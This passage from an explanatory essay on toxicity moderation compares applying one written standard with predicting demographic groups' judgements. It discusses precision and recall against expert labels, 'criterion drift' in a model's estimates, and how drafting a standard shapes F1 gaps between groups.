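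The third option is to apply one written standard to every post, whoever reads it. People who post can know the rules in advance, and a moderator can justify a decision by citing a clause instead of counting opinions. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) shows how to compare this approach with people's own judgements, by calculating precision and recall for each demographic group's ratings against labels from experts who followed guidelines. Agreement was low between the demographic groups in its data, but not among the experts.

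Following a standard and predicting a group's opinion are different tasks, and a model can switch from one to the other. Amin and colleagues had models estimate how many non-binary people would call a comment toxic. For a comment saying that men are trash, Qwen3 32B estimated 42%, and its written reasoning included the point that non-binary people were not the target. The true figure was 89%. Amin and colleagues call this switch "criterion drift" and found it in all the reasoning traces they inspected. A developer who wants a model to follow a written standard should therefore put it in the prompt, and one who wants a group's opinion should check the model's estimates against that group's labels.

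A written standard doesn't remove the disagreement between groups, because somebody has to draft it. EXIST's instructions count a woman's report of being groped as a YES, but a platform that wants to protect such reports would need the opposite rule. Even a classifier that applied a standard perfectly would have an F1 gap between women and men if the standard were closer to one group's view. Retraining the classifier to close that gap would make it misapply the standard, so anyone who objects to the gap should try to change the standard instead.
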